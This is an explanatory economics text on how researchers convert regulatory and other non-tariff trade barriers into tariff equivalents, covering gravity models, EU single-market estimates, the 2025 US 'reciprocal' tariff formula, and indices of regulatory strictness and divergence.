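Taglioni and Kee average over individual products, while the database averages over broad sectors and uses the GTAP elasticities instead. Either difference could change the result a good deal. In 2009, Kee and colleagues put the American average at 9.5 per cent. Negotiators could therefore put American barriers at 12.5 or 1.1 per cent, depending on whether they wanted a large or a small figure, and cite the same underlying method.

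### Treating missing trade as cost

Economists sometimes have no record of which rules apply to which products. This has been a common problem with services, so some researchers have attributed all unexplained gaps in trade to regulation. Abbyad and Herman describe how Park (2002) did this for seven service sectors in 51 countries.

Suppose the model predicts that a country will import 100 of business services, but it imports only 60. The model might be wrong about every country, so Park used the country whose imports most exceeded the prediction as a stand-in for free trade, rather than attributing the whole gap of 40 to barriers. If that country imported 120 when the model predicted 100, the importer of 60 imports half of what it would under free trade. Park assumed an elasticity of substitution of 5.6, which turns a halving of trade into a tariff equivalent of 13 per cent.

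Fontagné, Guillin and Mitaritonna (2011) thought that Park's unexplained gaps contained too many other influences. They added fixed effects for each country and treated a low importer effect as evidence of barriers. They kept σ at 5.6 but converted with σ − 1, or 4.6, so a halving of trade would give a tariff equivalent of 16 per cent. Their preferred estimates ranged from 8.8 per cent for government services to 98.4 per cent for water transport, and they concluded that Park's method systematically underestimated tariff equivalents.

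Both studies depend on the benchmark country being close to free trade, but it may import a lot for other reasons. Head and Mayer found that one major source of trade statistics reports much larger goods trade for Belgium and the Netherlands than another does, and they suspect it counts goods that only pass through those countries' ports. If economists used such a hub as the benchmark for goods, every other country would appear to have high barriers.

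Novy (2013) found a way to avoid choosing a benchmark. Keo and colleagues set out the derivation. They write Anderson and van Wincoop's equation for A's exports to B and for B's exports to A, and multiply the two together. The result contains both countries' average costs, which nobody can observe. But the same equation also describes A's sales to its own customers and B's sales to its own, and their product contains the same averages. Dividing one product by the other cancels the averages and the incomes, which leaves:

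tariff equivalent = (A's domestic sales × B's domestic sales ÷ (A's exports to B × B's exports to A))<sup>1 ÷ (2 × (σ − 1))</sup> − 1

The 2 in the exponent averages the costs in the two directions.

Suppose domestic sales are 100 in each country and exports are 10 each way. The fraction is 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100. If σ is 6, the exponent is one tenth and the tariff equivalent is 58.5 per cent. If σ is 9, the exponent is one sixteenth and the tariff equivalent is 33 per cent.

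Both figures cover everything that makes selling abroad harder than selling at home, including freight, tariffs, language and home bias as well as regulation. Keo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Anderson and van Wincoop that trade costs in rich countries were equivalent to a tariff of about 170 per cent. That total compounds 55 per cent for local distribution and 74 per cent for international trade. The 74 per cent in turn compounds 21 per cent for transport and 44 per cent for costs related to the border, of which regulation is only one.

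Novy's measure also leaves out any cost that falls equally on home and foreign suppliers. Suppose B adopts a safety rule that cuts its domestic sales from 100 to 80 and its imports from A from 10 to 8. The fraction becomes (100 × 80) ÷ (8 × 10), which is still 100, so the tariff equivalent does not change. Kee and colleagues' method uses only imports, which have fallen by 20 per cent. With an import demand elasticity of −2, the rule's tariff equivalent would be 10 per cent. The results differ because Novy's method compares foreign suppliers with home suppliers, while Kee and colleagues' compares imports with what they would have been without the rule.

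### Where the elasticity comes from

Most studies take the elasticity from earlier work. UNCTAD notes that economists usually use the import demand elasticities that Kee and colleagues published in 2008, although these do not suit every country and period. Carr and colleagues use the elasticities in the GTAP database so that their estimates are consistent with the model that will use them. Fontagné, Guimbard and Orefice (2022) provide a more detailed alternative, with a separate trade elasticity for each of about 5,000 product categories, estimated from differences in the tariffs that importers charge different exporters.

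That approach doesn't work for most services, because governments rarely charge tariffs on them. Economists who study services therefore have to assume an elasticity. Park chose 5.6, based on two earlier studies, and Berden and colleagues (2009) chose 4 in their study of trade between the EU and the United States. With Park's formula, halving trade is equivalent to a 13 per cent tariff if the elasticity is 5.6 and a 19 per cent tariff if it is 4. Abbyad and Herman point out that this choice does not affect how Park's method ranks countries. The ranking may therefore be useful even when the percentages are unreliable.

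Economists can check a tariff equivalent by asking how much trade would grow if a government reduced it. UNCTAD cites an estimate by Hoekman and Nicita (2011) that halving the tariff equivalent of non-tariff measures from 10 to 5 per cent would raise trade by 2 to 3 per cent. With a trade elasticity of 5, the same cut would raise trade between two countries by 26 per cent, if their average costs stayed the same. Part of the difference arises because a cut for all suppliers gives none of them an advantage over the others. But the comparison also shows the risk of estimating a tariff equivalent with one elasticity and simulating its removal with another.

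### When rules respond to trade

A gravity model can measure the effect of a rule only if the government did not adopt the rule because of the trade flows themselves. If a government regulates toys after a surge in imports, the rule will coincide with high imports in the data, and the regression will understate how much trade the rule prevents. The regression can also overstate the effect. If a powerful domestic industry already keeps imports low and lobbies successfully for a rule, the regression may attribute the low imports to the rule.

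Kee and colleagues tried to solve this by predicting where rules would exist from factors that should not themselves affect imports. One was the average use of rules by a country's five closest neighbours. Neighbours tend to adopt similar rules because they often have similar laws and cultures, and a rule in one country should not affect what another imports. That last assumption is doubtful where exporters treat a region as a single market. If several neighbours adopt a costly rule, an exporter may stop selling to the whole region, including countries without the rule.

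Governments may also adopt rules to replace tariffs. Taglioni and Kee describe a gradual shift of this kind in high-income countries, and cite Kee and Xie (2024), who found it more likely when the importer has plenty of capital or skilled workers and the exporter has plenty of labour. If a government introduces a rule just as a tariff falls, their effects on trade may cancel out, and economists need accurate tariff data to separate them.

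Carr and colleagues tested how much the choice of tariff data matters by using two sources to estimate how trade agreements had changed the cost of non-tariff measures in each sector. For clothing, the estimated increase was 4.4 per cent with one source and 2.3 per cent with the other.

Correcting for the timing of agreements made even more difference. A standard regression measures the effect of an agreement partly by comparing countries that have just signed one with countries that signed earlier. But trade between the earlier signatories may still be growing because of their own agreement, which makes them a poor comparison. When Carr and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated effect on wholesale and retail services changed from a 15.3 per cent reduction in cost to an 18 per cent increase. For communication services, a 4.5 per cent reduction became a 9.3 per cent increase. The uncorrected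 estimates were statistically significant, but after the correction no service sector had a significant result, so the data could not establish whether agreements had lowered costs in services.

### Blocked trade and unequal suppliers

Poisson estimation lets economists include pairs of countries that trade nothing, but other steps can remove them. UNCTAD excludes trade flows below $10,000 from its database, and in its notes it advises users to treat a tariff equivalent of zero as missing where there is very little trade. Someone who overlooked that advice could mistake a rule that had blocked nearly all trade for one that added nothing to the cost of trade. Novy's formula instead gives an infinite tariff equivalent when country A exports nothing to country B, because it divides by zero. The result is the same whether a rule blocked the trade or B's customers had no use for the product.

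Finally, a single elasticity implies that the same percentage cost has the same effect on every supplier. But a safety rule often costs a fixed sum, which is a larger percentage for smaller companies. If testing and documentation cost 1 million a year, they add 1 per cent to the costs of a company that spends 100 million and 20 per cent to those of a company that spends 5 million. The small company may leave the market, but this barely affects total trade, so the estimated tariff equivalent will be close to the large company's 1 per cent.

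There is evidence of such differences in food trade. Disdier and colleagues (2008), summarised by UNCTAD, studied exports of 690 farm and food products from 183 countries to the rich countries of the OECD. Across all exporters, safety rules and technical standards were associated with lower trade. When they separated the exporters, they found no significant effect on exports from OECD countries but a significant reduction in exports from developing countries. The average therefore overstated the effect on OECD exporters and understated it on exporters in developing countries.

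## How much of the number is regulation?

Tariff equivalents that economists infer from trade include much besides regulation. The European Union is a good place to ask how much of the total comes from regulation, because several teams of economists have estimated the same thing there and reached very different answers. Member states stopped charging each other customs duties in 1968, and in 1993 they launched the single market, in which countries either share product rules or accept goods that meet each other's rules. A French company pays no tariff when it sells in Germany, so any tariff equivalent at that border must come from something else.

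Politicians have mostly blamed regulation. In February 2025 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate of 44 per cent in a *Financial Times* article titled "Forget the US – Europe has successfully put tariffs on itself" (Bini Smaghi, 2025, *Europe's Internal Tariffs*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the figures in her State of the Union address that year, saying that internal barriers were equivalent to a 45 per cent tariff on goods and a 110 per cent tariff on services (quoted by the blogger glozematrix in *Claims about the EU's internal trade barriers are overblown*). The IMF (2025) also described the figures as "high trade barriers" in an article for the public.

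Some of the barriers are real. The Washington International Trade Association's *myth of a single market* describes renewable diesel that BP made in Rotterdam and sold in France. French tax rules required a laboratory test on every batch at the border, but not on the same fuel refined in France. The paint maker AkzoNobel keeps separate stocks for France, Spain and Italy, because each country asks for its own recycling mark and a one-litre tin has little room for all three. A gravity model should pick up both costs, since a company that sells only in its home country avoids them. But economists have little data on such rules, so they cannot check the model's total against a list of barriers.

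### The estimates for one market

The IMF's figures come from *Europe's Productivity Weakness*, a working paper by Adilbish, Cerdeiro and colleagues (2025). A later IMF note, *Making European Reforms a Success on the Ground* (2025), gives a figure of about 40 per cent for goods. In *What is the untapped potential of the EU Single Market?*, the ECB economists Bernasconi, Cordemans and colleagues (2025) estimated 67 per cent for goods, which is higher than the IMF's figures, and 95 per cent for services, which is lower. They also cite an estimate of 60 per cent for goods by Airaudo and colleagues (2025).

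The lowest figures come from Head and Mayer's *The United States of Europe* (2021). They found 13 per cent for the 15 countries that joined before 2004 (the EU15) and 8 per cent for all 28 members in 2017. They also converted the results of Santamaría, Ventura and Yeşilbayraktar, who studied trade between regions instead of countries, and got 42 per cent.

| Study | Area and year | Data and method | Goods | Services |
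|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and Mayer | EU15, 2017 | Trade within the EU, with domestic sales inferred | 13% | none |
| Head and Mayer | EU28, 2017 | The same | 8% | none |
| Santamaría and colleagues | European regions, 2011–2017 | Trade between regions of the same country and of different countries | 42% | none |
| IMF note | EU, 2022 | Manufacturing as a whole, with US states in the same model | about 40% | none |
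| Adilbish and colleagues | EU, 2020 | Customs data for exports and industry accounts for domestic sales, averaged over industries | 44% | 110% |
| Airaudo and colleagues | Euro area, 2020 | Gravity model | 60% | none |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | EU, 2022 (goods) and 2023 (services) | OECD trade data that include domestic sales | 67% | 95% |

These percentages are easier to judge when converted back into buying habits. Head and Mayer used an elasticity of 5, so their 13 per cent means that a country buys about 1.8 times as much from its own producers as from similar suppliers in another member state, after allowing for distance and language (1.13<sup>5</sup> is 1.84). Bernasconi and colleagues report that the same elasticity would raise their figure from 67 to 78 per cent, which implies a ratio of about 18.

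### Where the spread comes from

The elasticity therefore cannot explain why the ECB's figure for goods is so much higher than Head and Mayer's, because using the same elasticity for both widens the gap. The elasticity matters more for services. Bernasconi and colleagues used an elasticity of 7.8, which other economists had estimated for services, while the IMF used similar elasticities for goods and services. With an elasticity like the IMF's, the ECB's 95 per cent would have been about 115, close to the IMF's 110.

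A bigger difficulty is that the best gravity method can estimate how a border's cost has changed but not its level, because the fixed effects for pairs of countries absorb the cost of any border that was there throughout the period, such as the one between France and Germany. The studies agree that border costs within the EU have fallen. Head and Mayer found that the cost of trading goods fell by 38 per cent between 1960 and 2018, and Bernasconi and colleagues found a fall of 7 percentage points between 1995 and 2022.

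To estimate the level of border costs, economists replace country-pair fixed effects with characteristics they can measure, such as distance, a common language or a colonial past. Anything they leave out or measure badly can end up in the estimated cost.

Even distance is hard to measure, because economists also need the average distance that goods travel inside a country. Suppose the true figure is 100 kilometres but an economist enters 200, and trade halves when distance doubles. The model then predicts half as much domestic trade as it should. Actual domestic trade is twice the prediction, and with an elasticity of 5 the economist would find a border cost of 15 per cent where none exists. Head and Mayer measured distance in a way that should reduce this error. When they used methods closer to those of their 2000 study, their estimate for 1997 rose from 19 to 47 per cent.

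Re-exports, which are foreign goods that only pass through a country, can push the figure the other way when customs records include them. Suppose two countries each produce 100, sell 80 at home and export 20 to the other. Novy's formula, with σ at 6, gives a tariff equivalent of 32 per cent. Now suppose each country's customs records also include 10 of re-exports, so that exports appear to be 30. An economist who subtracts exports from production will get domestic sales of 70 instead of 80, and the tariff equivalent drops to 18 per cent. Head and Mayer inferred domestic sales from other data, so their low figures may partly reflect this problem.

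Trade statistics for services miss sales that companies make through local branches. If a French bank serves Spanish customers from a branch in Madrid, statisticians record no cross-border trade, although the customers have chosen a foreign supplier. Bernasconi and colleagues acknowledge that official figures may therefore understate how integrated services markets are. A tariff equivalent based on those figures will be too high.

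Estimates of whether Europe trades less freely than the United States can depend on the database. In a comparison described in the IMF's note, Rotunno and Cerdeiro used one database and confirmed Head and Mayer's finding that EU borders raise trade costs about as much as borders between American states do. When they used the regional database that Santamaría and colleagues built, they found that EU borders raise trade costs more.

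### Wine, houses and hotels

Home bias, buyers' preference for local products, lowers cross-border trade even where there is no barrier. Bini Smaghi, a former member of the ECB's executive board, gives the example of wine. Italians drink relatively more Italian wine and the French relatively more French wine, so the two countries trade little wine compared with how much they drink. The IMF's model counts the shortfall as a trade cost. Bini Smaghi thinks this helps explain why the IMF's tariff equivalents were 70 per cent for food and 120 per cent for textiles, but only 10 per cent for chemicals.

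That pattern fits his argument, since people care more about the origin of their cheese than of their solvents, but regulation could also explain it. The EU has harmonised its rules for chemicals much more than its rules for food, and Bernasconi and colleagues suggest that this may be why they too found lower costs for chemicals. Taste and regulation would both reduce trade in food, so trade figures alone cannot show how much each contributes.

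Migration shows how far the method can go wrong, because many people would stay near their families whatever the rules were. Head and Mayer applied the same kind of model to people living outside the country or state of their birth. For the EU15, they found that moving to another member state was equivalent to a tax of about 2,300 per cent, although EU citizens have had the right to work in other member states for decades. Regulation explains some of this, because pensions don't always transfer and countries don't always recognise foreign qualifications. But moving between American states, which share a language and a federal government, was still equivalent to a tax of 256 per cent.

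Trade in goods also shows home bias. Santamaría, Ventura and Yeşilbayraktar (2023) studied trade between 269 regions in 24 European countries and found that regions trade unusually heavily with other regions of the same country, and also within their own borders. National rules might explain why Bavaria buys more from Saxony than from Austria, but not why it buys so much from its own producers.

The estimates are strangest for services. According to glozematrix, who is not an economist, the IMF's average of 110 per cent for services includes about 190 per cent for real estate and 320 per cent for accommodation. People usually rent or buy homes near their work, so few would consider a flat in another country even if property law were identical across Europe.

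In a passage that glozematrix quotes, Adilbish and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for home bias and that their estimates "should be seen as upper bounds". Bernasconi and colleagues give the same warning about the ECB's figures. People who cite the numbers rarely repeat these warnings. For example, Bloomberg's *Europe's Own Trade Barriers Are Worse Than Trump's, ECB Finds* (2026) attributed the 67 and 95 per cent to barriers such as differing national rules and slow administration.

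Head and Mayer objected to this use of the numbers in a 2025 VoxEU column, *No, the EU does not impose a 45% tariff on itself*. In other work from that year, cited by Bernasconi and colleagues, they used Facebook data to measure social ties between people in different countries. The estimated border effects became much smaller once they controlled for those ties. People who know each other may trade more because they trust each other or hear about each other's products, and changing product rules would not directly create those ties.

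Bini Smaghi also objects that the IMF averaged old and new members, when newer members such as Poland and Croatia may need time to integrate. But Head and Mayer found a lower border cost for all 28 countries than for the 15 older members, which doesn't support this objection.

### Subtracting a benchmark

If home bias were equally strong everywhere, economists could remove it by comparing the EU with a market that has fewer barriers. The IMF did this in its later note by treating American states as separate countries in its model. It estimated costs of about 40 per cent between EU members and about 26 per cent between American states. Dividing 1.40 by 1.26 gives 1.11, so crossing an EU border rather than a state border is equivalent to an extra tariff of about 11 per cent. The IMF concluded that the EU still had room to integrate, but repeated that the estimated levels were upper bounds.

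The same division can be done for other estimates. An earlier IMF speech, *Scaling Up the Single Market to Boost Productivity* (2024), gave figures of about 45 per cent for the EU and 15 per cent for the states.

| Estimate for goods | Between EU members | Between US states | Extra cost of an EU border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and Mayer, 1997, older methods | 47% | 28% | 15% |
| Head and Mayer, EU15, 1997 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
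| Head and Mayer, EU15, 2017 | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Head and Mayer, EU28, 2017 | 8% | 10% | −2% |
| IMF speech, 2024 | about 45% | about 15% | 26% |
| IMF note, data for 2022 | about 40% | 26% | 11% |

The extra cost varies less than the separate estimates for each continent, because some errors affect both and cancel out. Head and Mayer's older methods more than doubled their estimates for the EU and the American states in 1997, but raised the extra cost by only 8 percentage points, from 7 to 15 per cent. Still, the IMF's estimate of the extra cost fell from 26 to 11 per cent within a year, mostly because its figure for the American states rose.

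Bini Smaghi's objection applies to this comparison too. He argues that Europeans have stronger cultural preferences for local products than Americans do, so some of the remaining 11 per cent may still be taste. The comparison can also hide regulation. American states have different rules, and any cost that these add to the 26 per cent is removed from the European figure as if it were home bias. Economists have no data on trade in services between American states, so they cannot make the same comparison for the 110 per cent.

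The Netherlands has the lowest estimated costs of trading with other EU members, for both goods and services, so Bernasconi and colleagues used it as a benchmark. They calculated that if the other members matched it, the tariff equivalent would fall by about 8 percentage points for goods, from 67 to 59 per cent, and by about 9 points for services, from 95 per cent. The cut for goods would make a product sold across a border about 5 per cent cheaper. In their simulations, cuts of this size increased trade within the EU by 4.4 per cent for goods and 14.5 per cent for services.

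The 8 and 9 points aren't a clean measure of regulation either. Some of the gap may come from the port of Rotterdam, which other countries cannot copy. Head and Mayer suspected that trade figures for some countries, including the Netherlands, counted goods in transit, although the ECB economists used different data. The points also leave out some regulatory costs, because Dutch exporters face 26 other countries' labels and tax systems too, and the comparison ignores any cost that the Netherlands shares with everyone else. Bernasconi and colleagues similarly call their estimate conservative because it assumes only that other countries catch up with the best current member.

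According to Bernasconi and colleagues, *The Low-Hanging Fruit of the Single European Market* (Fontagné and Yotov, 2025) compared each country's progress in each industry with the largest fall in trade costs that any pair of countries had achieved within the single market. It concluded that countries had gained only half of what membership could offer. This assumes that every pair could repeat the best pair's success, which is optimistic if that pair started with unusually high barriers.

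### The share that negotiators could remove

Governments negotiating a trade agreement need to know how much of a tariff equivalent they could remove, a share economists call actionability. The consultancy Ecorys used it in a 2009 study of trade between the EU and the United States by Berden and colleagues. Economists later drew on that study to assess the proposed trade agreement between the two.

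Suppose a sector's rules have a tariff equivalent of 20 per cent. An economist assumes that negotiators could remove half of it and that the agreement will achieve half of that, so the agreement reduces the cost by 5 percentage points. If another economist assumes that negotiators could remove 30 per cent of it and that the agreement will achieve a quarter of that, the reduction is 1.5 points. Both may have used the same gravity model, and the difference comes entirely from their assumptions about politics. Neither share depends on whether the rules are worth keeping, since negotiators can remove useful tests too.

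Carr and colleagues, writing for the UK trade department, criticise this method because it lacks an empirical basis and is hard to discuss with trade negotiators, who cannot know how large a reduction to assume. Some economists instead scale the reduction by the change in a published index of trade restrictions, but this works only if the index moves exactly in line with the cost.

Carr and colleagues prefer to measure what past agreements achieved. They start with a World Bank database that records which of nearly 1,000 provisions appear in each of 312 trade agreements. For each sector, they keep the chapters that should affect it, such as food safety and customs procedures for farm products. They then use a computer program to sort the agreements into groups of at least eight with similar contents. They estimate how much trade in the sector changed after each kind of agreement took effect,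 and convert the part that tariffs don't explain into a tariff equivalent. A government planning a similar agreement can use that figure without assuming a share.

Past trade agreements have been less successful than is usually assumed. Carr and colleagues cite Yotov and colleagues (2019), who found that only 54 per cent of trade agreements had increased trade. Felbermayer and Teti (2023) found that only 23 per cent had significantly reduced the cost of non-tariff measures, although trade rose by an average of 60 per cent among those that did. They also found that 9 per cent may have restricted trade.

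This method is sensitive to the choice of tariff data, as the clothing estimates showed. It also relies on past agreements, so if governments negotiate about a subject those agreements left out, such as the testing of AI models, economists will have no record from which to estimate the effect.

### When a whole trade deficit counts as a barrier

On 2 April 2025 US President Donald Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from most of the world. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Fact checking* describes the chart he held up. One column listed the duties that each trading partner supposedly charged the United States, "including currency manipulation and barriers to trade", and the other listed the lower rate that the United States would charge in return. The figures for the EU were 39 and 20 per cent. The Irish news site The Journal reported that the EU's actual tariffs on American goods averaged about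 5 per cent according to the White House, or 1 per cent according to the European Commission.

The White House had not measured any barriers. Its formula was:

rate attributed to a partner = US trade deficit with the partner ÷ US imports from the partner

Euronews (2025) repeated the calculation for the EU with the European Commission's figures. It divided the US deficit of €198.2 billion by the EU's €531.6 billion of exports to the United States, which gives about 37 per cent. The *New York Times* used American figures and got exactly 39 per cent. The White House then charged the EU a tariff of roughly half that rate.

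The Office of the US Trade Representative published a more technical-looking version of the formula. It multiplied imports by an elasticity of 4 and by 0.25, the share of a tariff that it expected to reach import prices. Since 4 times 0.25 is 1, together they left the result unchanged. The 0.25 also turned out to be far too low. Mayer reported at an event summarised by the Institut Jacques Delors (2026) that American consumers had paid 96 to 97 per cent of the tariffs. Using 0.96 instead of 0.25 would have reduced the EU's rate from 37 per cent to about 10 per cent.

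Even with the right numbers, the result would not have measured barriers. Suppose the United States buys 100 from a country and sells it 60, which gives a rate of 40 per cent. If the country abolished all its barriers and trade doubled in both directions, the rate would still be 40 per cent. A country that bought more from the United States than it sold there would get a negative rate, however high its barriers were. A gravity model at least controls for size and distance before attributing a shortfall to the border. The White House made no such adjustment and treated the entire deficit as the effect of foreign tariffs, regulations and currency policy.

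In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had relied on did not authorise the tariffs. The case was about the limits of the president's powers, not how his officials had calculated the rates.

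## How is divergence measured, as distinct from strictness?

Economists cannot tell from a shortfall in trade which rules caused it, but they can code each country's laws as numbers and check whether trade falls as the numbers rise. Most of these scores measure strictness, and only a few measure divergence.

Equally strict countries can diverge, as in the earlier example of headlight wipers and water jets. Even if both countries are lax, one may require only a red warning label and the other only a yellow one, so the manufacturer has to print both.

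### Scores for one country

The yes/no markers used by Kee and colleagues show only whether a country has any rule on a product. De Melo and Nicita describe three ways to summarise such records. The frequency index is the share of imported products with at least one measure, the coverage ratio is those products' share of import value, and the prevalence score is the average number of measures per product. Technical regulations apply to almost 40 per cent of product lines but about 55 per cent of world trade.

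None of these figures measures how much a rule requires, and two countries may enforce the same rule differently. Different ways of counting measures can also rank countries differently. Australia has fewer measures per product than Brazil, but it looks more heavily regulated when economists compare its count for each product with other countries' counts for the same product.

For services, economists mostly use the OECD's Services Trade Restrictiveness Index, which runs from 0 (most open) to 1 (most restrictive). *The Impact of Services Trade Restrictiveness on Trade Flows* (Nordås and Rouzet, 2017) lists its five policy areas: limits on foreign entry, limits on the movement of people, other discrimination, barriers to competition, and regulatory transparency. The OECD weights the measures instead of just counting them.

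A high score doesn't necessarily mean protectionism. In *Services Trade Costs in the United States* (2020), Benz and Jaax mention that American accounting firms must have licensed professionals as managers, and that foreign accountants must pass an exam and practise for at least a year. These rules restrict trade but may also protect clients from bad accountants. The index uses New York's rules for professional services to represent the whole United States, so it cannot show differences between New York and California.

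*The OECD Digital Services Trade Restrictiveness Index* (Ferencz, 2019) presented a separate index for digital trade. According to the OECD, average digital restrictions have risen in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region over the past decade and fallen in Africa and the Americas. Between 2014 and 2025, 44 countries introduced or substantially changed rules on sending data abroad. Most of these reforms are meant to protect data and consumers, but countries' approaches differ so much that companies struggle to plan compliance across a region. A score for each country does not isolate this cost of divergence.

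The Digital Trade Integration database covers more countries. *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) uses its records for 146 countries and 65 indicators. It classes a measure as restrictive if it treats foreign suppliers worse than domestic ones, treats online trade worse than offline trade, or distorts trade unusually heavily for what it achieves. A measure is enabling if it builds trust in digital trade or is an international agreement that helps countries' systems work together. A missing enabling policy also counts as a restriction, so a country can look restrictive because it lacks a law that would reassure customers.

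They then add up the measures without weights and acknowledge that this ignores each measure's scope and effect. China has the most restrictions (110), followed by India (82). China's restrictions mainly concern digital services, investment and data, while India's mainly concern equipment such as computers and phones. If India passed 28 more restrictions on equipment, the two would have the same score, but companies would still face very different rules in each country.

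*Measuring Regulatory Barriers Using Annual Reports of Firms* (Ge, 2023) measures regulatory barriers from companies' complaints instead of laws. Companies listed in the United States must disclose in their annual reports anything that may seriously harm their business. Ge trained a language model to find sentences about harmful foreign regulation, and used the results to estimate a yearly barrier score for 40 countries from 2006 to 2015. In a test on 400 sentences, the model flagged 92, of which 48 were false alarms. These errors could matter a good deal, because a single flagged sentence makes the whole report count as a complaint. Foreign rules that resemble American ones probably trouble these companies less, so the scores may mix a country's strictness with its distance from American law.

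### Scores for a pair of countries

Cadot and colleagues (2015) proposed a simple measure of divergence called regulatory distance, which de Melo and Nicita set out:

regulatory distance = number of product-and-rule combinations on which two countries differ ÷ number of combinations compared

Suppose an economist records whether two countries have each of four possible rules for AI software, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

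| Rule | Country A | Country B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test before sale | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports of serious incidents | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority local ownership | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Licence to operate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both countries have two of the four rules, so they are equally strict by that count. They differ on two of the four, so the regulatory distance between them is 0.5. De Melo and Nicita note that economists can also leave out rules that neither country has, which here would raise the distance to 0.67. Under the original formula, adding ten more rules that neither country has would lower the distance to 0.14, even though no law had changed.

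Equal weighting causes a more serious problem. Suppose country A drops its incident reports and adopts the local ownership rule. Both countries now require a safety test and local ownership, so the distance falls to zero while each country's count stays at two. But no company can be majority-owned by locals in both countries, so a supplier now needs a separate company in each. The measure shows perfect agreement when selling in both countries has become hardest, and A has also lost a safety rule.

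The safety test shows the opposite weakness, because regulatory distance misses one of the clearest kinds of friction. Both countries have a 1 in that row even if A rejects results from B's laboratories and the supplier has to pay for the same test twice.

Weights can help with the ownership problem. If the ownership rule counts three times as much as the others, country A scores 2 out of 6 and country B scores 4, so they no longer score as equally strict. The result depends on who chooses the weights. Pant and Huria (2025) applied different weights and a new scoring method to the OECD's data, which changed several properties of the index. Such weights normally reflect how much a rule restricts trade, so they would still not show how much harm the rule prevents.

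The OECD also has a weighted measure of divergence, the regulatory heterogeneity index. Nordås (2016), in *21st Century Trade Agreements & Regulatory Coherence*, describes it as the weighted share of measures on which two countries differ in a given sector, from 0 for identical rules to 1 for completely different ones. Norway and Sweden are the most similar pair, differing on 13 per cent of measures, and the United States and India are the least similar, differing on almost half. The average is about a quarter.

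These data also show that strict rules can be similar across countries. Countries restrict air transport heavily, but they tend to do it in the same way. Nordås found little overall movement towards similar rules between 2014 and 2015. Across seven sectors, 31 per cent of country pairs became more alike, 34 per cent became less alike, and the rest did not change. Telecommunications was the only sector in which more pairs converged than diverged, and trade agreements in that sector often bind governments to common principles of regulation.

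### How scores become tariff equivalents

Benz and Jaax included domestic sales in their gravity model so that the importer effect would not absorb the restrictiveness score. They multiplied the score by an indicator for cross-border trade, so the coefficient measures how much imports fall, relative to domestic sales, as the score rises. It ranged from −3.5 for transport to −7.3 for finance. In finance, a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 52 per cent less cross-border trade (e<sup>−0.73</sup> ≈ 0.48).

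Turning this into a tariff equivalent also requires an elasticity of substitution, σ, which tariff data can't supply for most services. *Estimating Tariff Equivalents of Service Trade Restrictions* (Bridger, 2022) follows Benz and Jaax in using the average from four other studies. Three of the four estimates come from companies' profit margins. In the standard theory, a company can charge far more than its costs only if its customers are reluctant to switch. A price 25 per cent above cost implies an elasticity of 5, and a price 50 per cent above cost implies 3.

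Profit margins show only indirectly how readily customers would switch between home and foreign suppliers. If banks earn high margins because regulators admit few competitors, for example, economists might mistake weak competition for customer loyalty. Ahmad and Schreiber (2024) report that margin-based estimates range from 1.33 for real estate to 5.4 for distribution.

The four studies put the elasticity for finance at between 1.60 and 4.18, with an average of 2.78. Suppose a country has a restrictiveness score of 0.2 in finance, and take Benz and Jaax's coefficient of −7.3. The tariff equivalent depends on the elasticity as follows:

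| Elasticity of substitution | Tariff equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1.60 (lowest study) | about 1,040% |
| 2.78 (average) | about 127% |
| 4.18 (highest study) | about 58% |

Benz (2017), in *Services Trade Costs*, estimated tariff equivalents as high as 2,000 per cent in sectors where trade responded little to cost, compared with 20 to 300 per cent in most others.

The main published estimates are less extreme. The table below gives medians, taken from *Quantifying the costs of regulatory barriers to trade in services* (Benz and Jaax, 2019) for 2014–2016 and from Bridger for 2021. The European Economic Area (EEA) is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

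| Sector | 2014–2016, outside the EEA | 2014–2016, within the EEA | 2021, outside the EEA | 2021, within the EEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | about 130% | 20–30% | 168% | 23% |
| Business services | about 100% | 20–30% | 44% | 9% |
| Transport | about 100% | 20–30% | 43% | 10% |
| Communication (2014–2016) or information services (2021) | about 100% | 20–30% | 49% | 6% |
| Insurance | about 60% | 5% | 46% | 4% |

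Both sets of estimates show that services trade costs much less within the EEA, but they differ on how much less and on the level of costs in most sectors. Bridger also tested whether trade changed when a country's score changed, instead of comparing countries with different scores. Only two of seven sectors, distribution and information services, showed a significant effect in this test. Six years of data contain few reforms, so the test may have been too weak.

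These tariff equivalents estimate the effect of cutting a country's score to zero, so they measure strictness, not what the country would gain by aligning its rules with a partner's. Benz and Jaax also simulated a partial cut in which the United States closed half the gap with the least restrictive country in each sector. Trade costs fell by an average of 9.7 percentage points across 17 sectors. They call this moving towards "global best practice", but "best" means only least restrictive. If the least restrictive country had no exam for accountants, copying it would count as an improvement. Bridger cautions that many of the rules in the index may protect consumers or the environment, so removing them might be a mistake.

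Nordås's OECD paper *The Trade Effect of Regulatory Differences* (2016) estimates the cost of divergence itself. It finds that the average difference between the rules of two fairly open countries is equivalent to a tariff of 20 to 75 per cent. The lower figure applies where buyers can easily find a local alternative, and the higher one where they can't. The gravity model's conversion formula gives both figures for the same loss of trade if the elasticity of substitution is about 4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

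Her results also suggest that divergence matters most where strictness is low. When two countries both had a restrictiveness score of 0.1, a reduction of 0.05 in their heterogeneity index was associated with about 12 per cent more services trade. When both scored 0.4, the same reduction was associated with only 3.5 per cent more, and when both scored above about 0.5, with less trade. This makes sense if the strictest rules keep foreigners out altogether, because a lawyer who cannot get a licence in a country gains nothing when its exam becomes more like the one at home.

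### What happens when governments close the gap

If divergence is costly, rules should raise prices less between countries that have aligned them. Cadot and Gourdon (2015) tested this in *NTMs, Preferential Trade Agreements, and Prices*, a working paper that became their 2016 article. Using import prices and data on rules in 65 countries, they estimated how much rules raised the price of each product with and without a trade agreement that coordinated standards. The average tariff equivalent of food safety and animal and plant health measures was 2.8 per cent without such an agreement and 2.2 per cent with one. For technical regulations, it was 5.6 per cent without and 4.1 per cent with. The combined tariff equivalent was about a quarter lower with an agreement.

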